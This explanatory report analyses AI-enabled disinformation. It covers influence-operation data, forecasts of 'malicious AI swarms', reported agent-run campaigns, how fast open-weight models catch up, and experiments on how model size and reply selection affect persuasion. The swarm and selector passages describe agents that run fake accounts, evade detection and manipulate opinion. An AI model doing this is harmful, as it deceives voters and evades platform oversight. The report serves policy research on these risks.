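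| France and Spain, probably for Russian clients | Patriotic advertisements, followed by political posts once people had subscribed | $21,400 | 184,200 / 5,400 |
| Iran, aimed at the US | Political memes and messages to journalists and politicians | None reported | None reported / 79,400 |
| Israel, for hire | Automated AI comments that made its main accounts look popular | $100 | 32,500 / 248,000 |

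The fake think tank spent at least $16 per follower on advertising, while the network in France and Spain spent about 11 cents. Elaborate AI personas evidently did not guarantee an audience. Follower counts are a rough measure, however, because some followers may be fake. Meta's reports also cover only the networks it caught.

Two other measurements support the distribution view. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* found that inauthentic pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X halved their output between 2024 and 2026, probably using AI to improve quality. If a shortage of text had been limiting propagandists, cheap AI should have led them to post more.

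The monitoring company Cyabra studied six midterm races in 2026 and estimated that one in nine posts about them came from inauthentic accounts. UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* reported that real users still received 99.8% of views on X. If the one-in-nine estimate also holds for X alone, the average fake post there received about a sixtieth as many views as the average real one. But a paid influencer may count as a real user, so the 99.8% could include views of the most effective part of a campaign.

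### AI swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, later published in Science, that AI could do much of the work of distributing disinformation as well as writing it. Supporters of the distribution view assume that AI mainly writes. The paper defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

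Schroeder, Cha and colleagues start from the same evidence as the sceptics. In Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They attribute part of this to the limits of human labour. AI agents could identify receptive communities, join them, talk to members for months and test many versions of a message. They could also make an opinion look popular, which matters because people are often influenced by their peers. For example, a voter who never looks for propaganda may still notice that everyone in a local gardening group seems to have turned against a trade agreement.

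Most of this is a forecast, and its authors describe the harms as conditional. In October 2026, in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues still found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They describe four levels of automation: people using AI to write, people directing many AI personas, agents that adapt a campaign with less supervision, and agents that also revise its intermediate goals. They expect mixed teams of people and AI before full swarms, and caution that the low cost of generating text does not show how much a whole campaign would cost.

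A simulation supports one part of the forecast. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), agents that knew very little about their teammates coordinated almost as strongly as agents that planned together. An operator might therefore not need to give a network many instructions. The experiment is weaker evidence about reach, because the ordinary users were also simulated.

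More direct evidence appeared in September 2026, when The New York Times reported on campaigns from Iran, China and Israel. The Indian Express reprinted the story as *Iran and China create first-of-their-kind autonomous AI influence campaigns*. In it, US officials and security researchers said that hundreds of agents built on open Chinese models had opened fake accounts and filled them with posts. Nearly 80,000 people followed the Iranian accounts. Anews' *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026) added that officials and researchers considered the campaigns relatively crude, although AI had handled nearly the entire process in some of them.

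Meta gives a different account of what appears to be the same Iranian network. It attributed the activity to "operators" and said only that some of the content was AI-generated. It removed 35 accounts with about 79,400 followers. The officials may have had intelligence that Meta lacked, or the press account may overstate the agents' independence. A Meta spokesperson told Axios that engagement was "meaningful but limited" and that no politician or news outlet had accepted the network's offers to collaborate (*Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists*, 2026).

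The Israeli company IntelEye confirmed more details of its own project, which it called a defensive experiment. ynet's *צבאות הבוטים" של איראן וסין, החשש בארה"ב* reported that the company bought about 10,000 accounts and used agents built on a DeepSeek model to run about 1,000 of them. The agents chose their own topics, wrote the posts and tried to start conversations with users, the kind of use that Simon and colleagues had declined to speculate about. According to Okaz's *هل تحوّل الذكاء الاصطناعي إلى سلاح في حرب النفوذ؟*, a co-founder said the agents had limited success in engaging people. Meta said its automated systems had removed most of the accounts.

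IntelEye's experiment shows that agents can replace a lot of labour. If one person can manage 20 accounts, 1,000 accounts would take 50 people. But the company still had to buy the accounts, and few users responded. The commercial Israeli network in Meta's report is better evidence that AI can make distribution cheaper, since it gained a large following with almost no advertising. Nobody has shown, though, how many of the followers were real or whether the automated comments attracted them.

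### Small audiences and other aims

Some operations don't need a mass audience, because a thousand abusive messages can silence a journalist even if nobody else reads them. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told the Associated Press that Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese campaign, is bad at imitating Americans and that there was "no chance it tips the balance" in political debate (*Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X*, 2026). But he said it had been more effective at suppressing information, and that its accounts often harassed members of the Chinese diaspora.

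Propagandists may also want to make people doubt information in general. The Cipher Brief's *The Last Undefended Perimeter* argues that once fakes are common, people can dismiss genuine evidence as fake. In that case, volume might matter even if no single fake convinces anyone. The article still lists "a distribution channel" among the things an attacker needs, because fakes that nobody sees can't create much doubt.

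The argument may also apply differently outside wealthy democracies. Only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, which limits how many people an online campaign can reach directly. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues point out that these users include journalists, officials and religious leaders, whose views spread through radio and conversation. Models write less well in many African languages, but moderation tools also work less well in them.

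*Generative Propaganda* (2025) questions whether cost and distribution are the main limits. It found that political consultants and influencers often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risks, and that social context strongly affected whether content resonated. These constraints apply less to an anonymous foreign contractor than to a local consultant with a reputation to protect.

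### Release decisions and platform enforcement

If distribution is the main limit, withholding a model just because it writes well, or keeping it small, does little to reduce disinformation. Effort would be better spent on finding false accounts, the businesses that sell them and the influencers who take undisclosed payments. In the Integrity Institute's *Don’t Let Generative AI Distract Us from the Real Election Risks*, a former platform employee argues that "the generation of content is not the key problem" and that platforms have yet to fix known weaknesses.

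Schroeder, Cha and colleagues take the threat from AI more seriously but recommend many of the same measures. They want platforms to monitor continuously for suspicious coordination, outside auditors to check the results, and governments to disrupt the market for manipulation. Meta says it found this year's networks through behaviour, technical traces and links between accounts, which are hard to disguise completely however good the writing is. It also found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts in Pakistan, probably created in advance so that they would have aged by the time they were used. Removing such accounts denies them to every potential buyer, whichever model the buyer planned to use.

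However, platforms may not make the effort, since fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that platform revenue depends on. The Cipher Brief reports that the US government has closed or reduced several of the bodies that tracked foreign operations. Where enforcement is weak, restricting models becomes more valuable as a second line of defence. Developers that host models can also help platforms directly. Meta, for example, found the Russian think tank after OpenAI shared information about it.

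The swarm argument gives developers a reason to test abilities other than writing before release. A model that writes slightly better columns would save the contractor little money, but one that beats existing open models at opening accounts, avoiding detection and winning real followers might save most of the budget.

The distribution view would be hard to defend if agent-run networks repeatedly reached large numbers of real people without buying accounts, advertising or influencers' help. It would also be weaker if their accounts lasted as long as human-run ones and cost much less, or if their conversations changed the minds of people who had not sought out propaganda. Follower totals are not enough to test this, so platforms would need to publish how many genuine users saw each network's posts, how long its accounts lasted and what its operators paid for promotion. Researchers could then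 compare the cost of reaching a person with and without agents.

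## How long a withheld capability stays out of reach

Withholding a model does not stop other people from obtaining the same capability. They may build an equivalent model, steal the weights, copy the model's behaviour through the developer's service, or follow a published method. Once any of them posts a comparable model for download, withholding the original protects very little. The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. By one measure, the lag was about three months in December 2026, but open models took much longer to match GPT-3.

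### Routes out of the laboratory

OpenAI described GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, in May 2020 and let outsiders use it only through an API. Scott Logic's *The Rise of Open Weights* gives an estimated training cost of several million dollars, far more than the roughly $50,000 of computing used for the Brown University copy of GPT-2. EleutherAI, a volunteer group, set out to build an open equivalent anyway. Its founders included Connor Leahy, who had copied GPT-2 as a student.

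| Model | Date | Parameters | Who could get the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 175 billion | Nobody outside the company and its partners |
| GPT-Neo (EleutherAI) | March 2021 | 2.7 billion | Anyone |
| GPT-J (EleutherAI) | June 2021 | 6 billion | Anyone |
| GPT-NeoX (EleutherAI) | February 2022 | 20 billion | Anyone |
| OPT (Meta), largest version | May 2022 | 175 billion | Approved researchers |
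| BLOOM (BigScience, an international research project) | July 2022 | 176 billion | Anyone who accepted its licence |

The public therefore waited just over two years for a model of GPT-3's size. Even then, BLOOM was generally weaker in English, and OpenAI had meanwhile trained GPT-3 to follow instructions better. But not every attacker needed a model as capable as GPT-3. GPT-J came out about a year after GPT-3, and it was enough for Yannic Kilcher to build GPT-4chan. How much protection withholding gives depends on how capable a model the attacker needs, and crude propaganda may not require a very capable one.

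A leak is much faster than replication. On 24 February 2023, Meta announced its LLaMA models, which ranged from 7 to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied. By 3 March, about a week later, someone had posted a link to the files on 4chan. Meta had reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests, so the leak gave the public a model of roughly GPT-3's ability at less than a tenth of the size. Programmers soon had the smallest version running on a laptop. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, begins a timeline of important open-weight models with LLaMA, although Meta did not offer a version for general download until Llama 2 in July.

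LLaMA could continue a passage of text but was poor at following instructions. Ten days after the leak, a Stanford University team showed in *Alpaca* (Taori and colleagues, 2023) that it could cheaply learn to follow them from another model's output. The team had an OpenAI model write 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, for less than $500, then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them for about three hours, for less than $100. When team members compared answers without knowing which model wrote them, they preferred Alpaca's 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times.

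The $600 covered only the last step, because Meta had already paid to train LLaMA. The comparison also overstated Alpaca's ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) found that models trained this way picked up a stronger model's style but little of its knowledge or accuracy. That is a serious defect in a medical assistant, but it matters less to a propagandist, who wants confident, readable prose and may not care whether it is true.

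A developer can also keep its method secret, but only until somebody else works it out and publishes it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but didn't explain the training in detail. The Chinese company DeepSeek developed its own method and published it in January 2025, together with the weights of its R1 model. Other developers could then start from DeepSeek's paper. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that R1 was 130 days behind at launch, the number of days since o1-preview came out.

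Some of what makes a model strong can be bought. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, reports that leading American labs pay enormous sums for new datasets and training environments (simulated tasks on which a model can practise). Labs that trail them, often in China, buy the same material later at a steep discount. An ability can spread this way even if nobody steals weights or copies a rival model's answers.

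### How analysts measure the lag

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score per model. In October 2025 it estimated that the best open-weight models had been about three months behind the best models of any kind, on average, since January 2023. In May 2026 it estimated an average lag of four months for that year so far. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its analysts took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The best open-weight model scored an average of 8 points below the best model of any kind, about the same as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

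Raschka used a different index, from the company Artificial Analysis, and a simpler rule. When Moonshot, a Chinese developer, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, Raschka looked for the first public closed model with at least the same score. That was Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

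By this method the lag grows by a day every day and drops when a better open model arrives. Over a full cycle,

average lag = lag at release + ½ × time until the next better open model

If the next open model came 100 days after Kimi K3.1 Pro, the lag would average 114 days over that period and reach 164 days by the end. Measuring the lag on the day an open model launches therefore gives the figure most favorable to open models.

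Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, measured the lag by the length of task that a model can finish half the time, counted in hours of human work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models reach a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones. It also estimates that the length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, which allows a conversion from time into ability:

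ratio of task lengths = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time) = 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

With a lag of 4.4 months, if the best open model could finish seven-hour tasks, the best closed one could finish tasks of about twelve hours. If closed models began improving twice as fast, the same lag would mean a threefold difference in task length, so the gap in ability can widen even when the lag in months stays constant.

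Mozilla puts the doubling time for open models at 3.9 months. At those rates they would catch up in about eleven months. That seems unlikely, because Epoch AI's estimate of the lag rose slightly between 2025 and 2026. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer called its report partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

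### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | Yardstick | Lag of the best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Combined score from many tests, averaged since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The same kind of score, averaged since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can finish | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index, on one day | 3 months |

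Estimates of the lag vary partly because they define catching up differently. Epoch AI counts a statistical tie as catching up. If it required the open model to score strictly higher, its estimate would rise from four months to six.

The choice of tests matters even more. Raschka calculated that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, scored models against the best result on the tests typical of each period. It concluded that the same Llama model was the first open one to catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was by then more than 16 months old. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applied an index built from today's hard tests to every model since 2023 and warned that the early ones score so low that their order is unreliable.

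Developers can also train models for the tests. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers have not seen, and that its own estimate of the lag may therefore be too short. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, had excellent scores, but in *On Kimi K3* Zvi Mowshowitz judged that it was at least four months behind in practice, and probably six.

The lag also varies by skill. According to Mozilla, Kimi K3 led a ranking for building web pages but was well behind Claude Fable 5 on professional knowledge work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. None of these indexes measures how well a model writes propaganda in a particular language, so the general lag is only a rough guide to how long a propagandist would have to wait.

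All these estimates also measure past lags. On 3 December Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on Raschka's index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. The three-month lag means that Kimi had matched a score set three months earlier, and nobody yet knew when an open model would reach 368. A developer deciding whether to withhold a new model has to assume that future open models will follow about as closely as past ones did.

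### From a data centre to a home computer

Not everyone can run the strongest open models, even though their weights are published. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights fill about 1.56 terabytes. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla's configuration for running it calls for at least 64 specialised chips, and that Mozilla describes such a model as open but not runnable by most people who have it.

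Epoch AI's latest estimate of this second delay dates from August 2025. Its analysts calculated that Nvidia's RTX 5090, a high-end gaming card costing under $2,500, could hold a model of up to about 40 billion parameters if each parameter took roughly half a byte. They then compared the best models of that size with the best models of any kind.

| Test | Average lag of models that fit on one gaming card |
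|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro, questions from many academic subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond, difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena, where people choose between two models' answers | 12.4 months |

These lags are measured from the overall frontier, so they include the time open models take to catch up. Epoch AI found in 2025 that this took three months on average. Subtracting that leaves roughly three to nine months between the best open model and one that runs at home.

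The LM Arena result is the closest of the four to a test of appealing prose, and its lag is the longest. But a year's lag there is a modest difference in how people rate the answers. Epoch AI found that the best models gained about 80 rating points a year, and the site's ratings translate into a probability:

chance that a user prefers the stronger model = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−points ÷ 400))

With a difference of 80 points, users would prefer the newer level of ability in 61% of comparisons, so they would still choose the year-old level in almost four out of ten. They were judging useful answers rather than covert propaganda, but a difference of this size would hardly stop a contractor who can edit the drafts.

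The second delay may have changed since 2025. Mozilla found in September 2026 that the best open model was only three points behind the closed leader on Artificial Analysis's index, while the best model that fits on a single chip was 23 points behind. Hardware was therefore a much larger obstacle than closed weights. But Epoch AI found that models for gaming cards were improving faster on LM Arena than the frontier was, by 125 points a year.

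Only some attackers have to wait for a version that runs on a home computer. The contractor campaigning against the trade agreement could pay an independent host to run Kimi K3 on the day the weights come out. The extra months before a home version arrives protect mainly against people who will only run the model on their own machines, perhaps because they fear a host will keep records.

### What could lengthen the lag

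Chinese laboratories publish the strongest open-weight models, so limits on the laboratories' computing power could delay everyone who relies on those models. Chinese companies had used overseas data centres to reach advanced chips they could not import. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for such chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* notes that Chinese companies already have far less computing power than their American rivals, although lower customer demand lets them use more of it for training.

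The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. By the formula above, going from six months between releases to twelve would add three months to the average lag, even if each new model launched as close to the frontier as before. This assumes that no other open developer fills the gap.

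Raschka's figures suggest how far other developers could replace Chinese open-weight models. If every Chinese one had vanished on 3 December, the best remaining open-weight model would have been Ergo, and the lag would have risen from three months to six. But weaker Chinese models might also slow American ones. Thinking Machines, for example, used data from a Kimi model to train Inkling. A chip rule also cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

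Closed developers can also make their models harder to copy, as OpenAI has done by protecting its models' hidden reasoning. This closes off a valuable source of training data, but probably not the main one. Mowshowitz thinks Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on Claude's answers, and that this explains only part of the model's strength. Interconnects argues that people who focus on such copying overlook how much training environments contribute.

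Withholding the strongest models entirely would give more protection, because rivals cannot query a model they have no access to. Restricting one version of a model gives less protection when another version is public. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, available only to verified organisations. An open-weight model that matched Fable 5.2 could therefore come close to Mythos 5.2 as soon as someone removed the open-weight model's safeguards.

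Public comparisons leave out models that companies never release. Epoch AI and Raschka both acknowledge this. If a company finishes a model in January and releases it in May, and an open model matches it in August, the measured lag is three months but the company has been ahead for seven:

lag behind the internal model = lag behind the public model + months kept internal

Withholding models can make the measured lag shorter than the real one. If closed developers stopped releasing new models, open models would eventually match the last closed model released, and the measured lag would fall to zero however far ahead the unreleased models were.

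### What a few months are worth

A recent discovery in cryptography shows how developers can use such a lead. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, and both companies reported them to the US government. Newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics, are already available as a replacement. The companies' own move to these standards had been several years away, but they now plan to make it in the first half of 2027, starting with critical systems.

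In *Feds*, Matishak and Martin (2026) report that US security agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up the same change. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026), the agencies expect criminals and hostile states to gain such abilities eventually and want to strengthen systems before then.

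The value of the delay depends on how quickly organisations can make the change. If they replace their systems at a steady rate,

share of systems safe when attackers catch up = months of delay ÷ months needed to replace them all

up to a maximum of 100%. An organisation that needs seven months, from December to the end of June, would have replaced 43% of its systems after three months and 86% after six. A hospital network that needs three years would have replaced 8% after three months. Replacing the critical systems first makes the early months worth more than these percentages suggest. Even a complete replacement does not protect old messages that an attacker has already copied and can decrypt later.

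Nobody outside the companies knows how long this delay will last. The three-month lag applies to the general ability of public models, but these discoveries came from a specialised skill in unreleased models, so open models may need much longer to catch up. The announcement may shorten the delay, since attackers now know there is something to find. The agencies did not name the affected systems, so attackers have more searching to do.

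A fix also has to reach users before attackers learn from it. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes in its code but had not yet sent them to users. A developer's lead is useful until the update reaches users' machines, and publishing the fix too early can shorten that lead.

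Disinformation has no replacement standard to install, so a delay mostly just postpones the harm. It is worth roughly

months of delay × extra harm per month that the new model would have caused

and the extra harm is small if last season's open model already writes good enough columns.

Even a short delay can be valuable if it lasts until after the vote. If the vote on the trade agreement is ten weeks away, a model that stays out of reach for three months cannot affect it. If the vote is a year away, the contractor will have an equivalent model for the last nine months of the campaign, when most voters start paying attention.

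## How much model size matters to persuasion and disinformation

Withholding the best closed model from propagandists does more good if the older or smaller models they would use instead are much less persuasive. Since 2019, researchers have tested this by having people read text from models of different sizes, or chat with the models, and then asking what they believed. Larger models were usually more persuasive, but their advantage shrank once models could write coherently. Changes in training or instructions that took few resources often mattered as much as size.

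### GPT-2 and the North Korean ship

The Cornell University surveys that made OpenAI more willing to publish the full GPT-2 later became part of *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020). To compare model sizes, the researchers had GPT-2 continue a New York Times article about the United States seizing a North Korean cargo ship from its first one or two sentences. People recruited online then judged how credible the result was.

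For the first surveys, in the summer of 2019, the researchers kept three or four of every 20 stories, according to Solaiman and colleagues, and rejected those with bad grammar, factual mistakes or sudden changes of subject. Two of the three stories kept from the 355-million-parameter model still contained mistakes that the paper's appendix gives as examples of what the researchers filtered out, such as a congressman chairing a committee that doesn't exist. Even so, about 66% of readers found that model's stories credible. The two larger models scored about 75%, statistically similar to the real article.

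That comparison is rough, because the researchers surveyed readers about the model sizes on different dates and gave the smallest model two sentences to continue but the full model sometimes only one. A follow-up that autumn was more consistent, and nobody hand-picked the stories. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each size, and a program removed advertisements and other stray text. For each size, 200 people each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, and the researchers combined the three ratings into a score out of 10.

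Roughly doubling the model from 355 million to 774 million parameters raised the average score by 0.65 points. Roughly doubling it again to 1.5 billion added only 0.19, too little to distinguish from chance. The full model's advantage was mainly in its best stories. Nineteen readers gave it perfect marks, compared with 14 for the 774-million-parameter version, so a propagandist who picks the best drafts might gain slightly more from the larger model than the averages suggest.

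Stories from models of different sizes differed more in accuracy than in believability, and readers who noticed a mistake often explained it away because the story seemed plausible. One reader did object that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Several suspected "fake news", but nobody wrote that a machine might be the author.

However, Kreps and colleagues found that reading the stories did little to change people's views on foreign policy. The surveys therefore show that increasing GPT-2's size made its stories more believable, up to a point, but not that it made them more persuasive.

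### Twenty-four models and 720 messages

The next large experiment, *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), later published in the journal PNAS, measured opinions directly. Twenty-four models each wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten US political issues, including border restrictions, assisted suicide and foreign aid, for a total of 720 messages. In April and May 2024, 25,982 American adults rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on one of the issues. Before rating, most read a message written by a model, some read one written by a person, and the rest read nothing.

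Twenty-two of the models were open-weight, with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned them all on the same 10,000 general-purpose examples so that differences in post-training would not distort the comparison. The other two were GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, among the best closed models at the time. Their sizes are secret, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters and checked that larger guesses gave similar results.

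A model of average size moved its readers 5.77 points towards its side. The gain from using a larger model followed a logarithmic rule:

extra points ≈ 1.26 × ln(larger model's parameters ÷ smaller model's parameters)

Doubling a model's size therefore adds about 0.9 points, and multiplying it by ten adds about 2.9. Each extra parameter adds much less as models grow. Gaining those 2.9 points takes 9 billion more parameters for a model with 1 billion, but 900 billion more for a model with 100 billion.

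Even this rule may overstate the advantage of the largest models. It predicts a gap of about 4.7 points between a 7-billion-parameter model and one with 300 billion, but in direct comparisons neither GPT-4-Turbo nor Claude 3 Opus was significantly more persuasive than Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B. With only 30 messages per model, though, a real difference could have gone undetected. The gains might also level off sooner than the rule implies, but Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that more flexible curves fitted the data better.

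To find out why larger models did better, the researchers scored every message out of three, based on whether it was legible, addressed the assigned issue, and argued for the assigned side. The study estimated that models averaging two or less persuaded nobody. Persuasiveness rose steeply between average scores of 2.5 and 3. Once the researchers adjusted for this score, model size no longer had a statistically significant effect. Message length, reading difficulty, and moral or emotional language did not reliably predict persuasiveness either.

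The best closed models already had perfect scores, so they could not improve on this measure. The researchers did not plan the analysis in advance, and they warn that it can't prove coherence was the cause, because something else that varies with size might also matter. The explanation is still plausible, because a message that drifts off its subject or argues for the wrong side is unlikely to persuade anyone. It also gives some support to Puri's assumption that models under 30 billion parameters write well enough for a propaganda campaign, at least for short messages in English.

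If larger models mainly make fewer mistakes, a propagandist can make up for a small one with editing. The number of drafts needed depends on the usable-output rate, the share of outputs that are ready to post after at most a light edit:

drafts needed = posts wanted ÷ usable-output rate

To get 1,000 usable posts, the contractor campaigning against the trade agreement would need about 1,050 drafts from a large model if 95% are usable, or about 1,670 from a small model if 60% are. At ten seconds per draft, using the small model would add less than two hours of checking.

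### Size against post-training in conversation

Unlike a 200-word message, a chatbot can answer objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models in conversations with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position, chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a written message, and about two-fifths of the effect remained a month later.

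This time the researchers measured scale by training compute. Across all models, each tenfold increase in compute added 1.59 percentage points to the effect. The gain was 1.83 points among open models that the researchers post-trained identically, but only 0.32 points among models post-trained by their own developers, where the uncertainty range included zero.

OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.76 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.51) or xAI's Grok 3 (9.05), although those two probably took much more compute to train. The August 2024 version moved them by only 8.62 points. The two versions were thought to be the same size, so the difference probably came from OpenAI's later post-training.

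The study allows a comparison between size and other ways of making a model more persuasive:

| Change | Estimated gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | 1.59 |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o, at the same size | 3.50 |
| Choosing the best of at least 12 replies from an 8-billion-parameter model | About 3 |
| Instructing the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
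| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |

The result in the last row supports those who doubted that personalised propaganda would be much more effective. The technique in the row above takes almost no effort, because anyone who can write instructions for a model can ask it for facts and evidence.

Large models were not reliably more accurate either. In one experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's factual claims were inaccurate, about the same as for an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Among models with identical post-training, larger ones made fewer errors. But the methods that increased persuasion most also tended to reduce accuracy. Telling a model to invent information did not seem to make it more persuasive, since a 405-billion-parameter Llama told to do so did no better than one told to use facts.

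### A small model with a large helper

The table's row on choosing replies covers the study's most striking result for small models. Llama 3.1 8B, which can run on a laptop, at first moved opinions by about 6 points. When a second program chose its replies, it moved them by about 9, as much as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o did. Kobi Hackenburg says in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) that "very small, widely-available models" can be fine-tuned to match massive proprietary ones.

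However, a version of GPT-4o chose the small model's replies. The researchers had fine-tuned it on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind. At each turn, Llama wrote at least 12 replies and this selector picked one. Fine-tuning open models directly on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations added only 0.26 points, which could have been chance. So the result shows that a small model can write replies as persuasive as GPT-4o's, but not that it can recognise them.

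The three-point gain is still large compared with the effect of size. The study estimates that Llama 3.1 8B took about 7.5 × 10²³ operations to train and GPT-4.5 about 2.1 × 10²⁶, or 280 times as many. That is about 2.4 tenfold steps:

log₁₀(280) × 1.59 ≈ 3.9 points

Selection therefore provided about three-quarters of the gain that the overall trend predicts from moving to GPT-4.5. That prediction is rough because GPT-4.5's compute was estimated from comments by industry insiders. The trend for commercially trained models has a weaker slope and predicts a gain of only about 0.8 points from the same move.

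Selection also offsets some of the computation saved by using a small model. Writing 12 replies with 8 billion parameters takes as much computation as writing one with 96 billion, not counting the work of selection. An operator could generate all 12 replies on one machine, but each selected answer would take longer.

A propagandist who copied the method in 2025 would have needed OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where the company could have noticed the misuse and closed the account. Open-weight models have since overtaken GPT-4o, so someone could probably build a selector on one of them, although the study did not try this. The training data is harder to replace. At £1 per conversation in participants' fees, an equivalent set would cost about £56,000. If someone published a trained selector, everyone else could skip that expense. A research group deciding what to release should therefore worry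 more about a good selector, or the conversations used to train it, than about another ordinary 8-billion-parameter model.

Selection helped less with models that developers had already post-trained, adding 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that such models may give more consistent replies, which leaves less variation to select from. The technique therefore narrows the gap between small and large models even when applied to both.

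Human selection may not work as well. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people picked the most persuasive of several AI drafts for others to read. The chosen drafts did no better than unselected ones. Editors can probably spot a flawed message more easily than they can predict which of two good ones will persuade a stranger.

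### Newer models and specialised small ones

Experiments with later models also found large differences that size does not obviously explain. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people, using arguments about university fees for illegal immigrants and about the minimum wage. In the first of two experiments, chatbots raised support for the immigration policy by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a short campaign video. The comparison was unequal because participants typically exchanged seven messages with the chatbot but watched the video for a minute at most.

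In the second experiment, in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect, 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 at 15.6, Gemini 3 at 14.7 and Grok 4 at 11.8. The instructions mattered more than the choice of model. GPT-5 moved opinions by 20.4 points when simply told to persuade, but only 11.0 when told to rely on information. The same instructions to rely on information made Claude and Grok more persuasive, so telling a model to use facts and evidence does not always backfire or always help. Well-tested instructions could therefore make a weaker model more persuasive than a stronger model with bad instructions.

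Another experiment helps explain AI's advantage. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with several groups of people, among them professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters. The debaters chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI was still more persuasive by 4.6 percentage points. It wrote replies averaging 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54.

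The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place. They also tested a version of the AI restricted to writing at human length and speed. Against the coached debaters, the normal AI led by 4.1 points, but the restricted AI had no lead. The restriction cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across humans and machines, the number of claims strongly predicted how persuasive a speaker was, whether or not the claims were true. Participants were also very poor at noticing which speakers made false claims.

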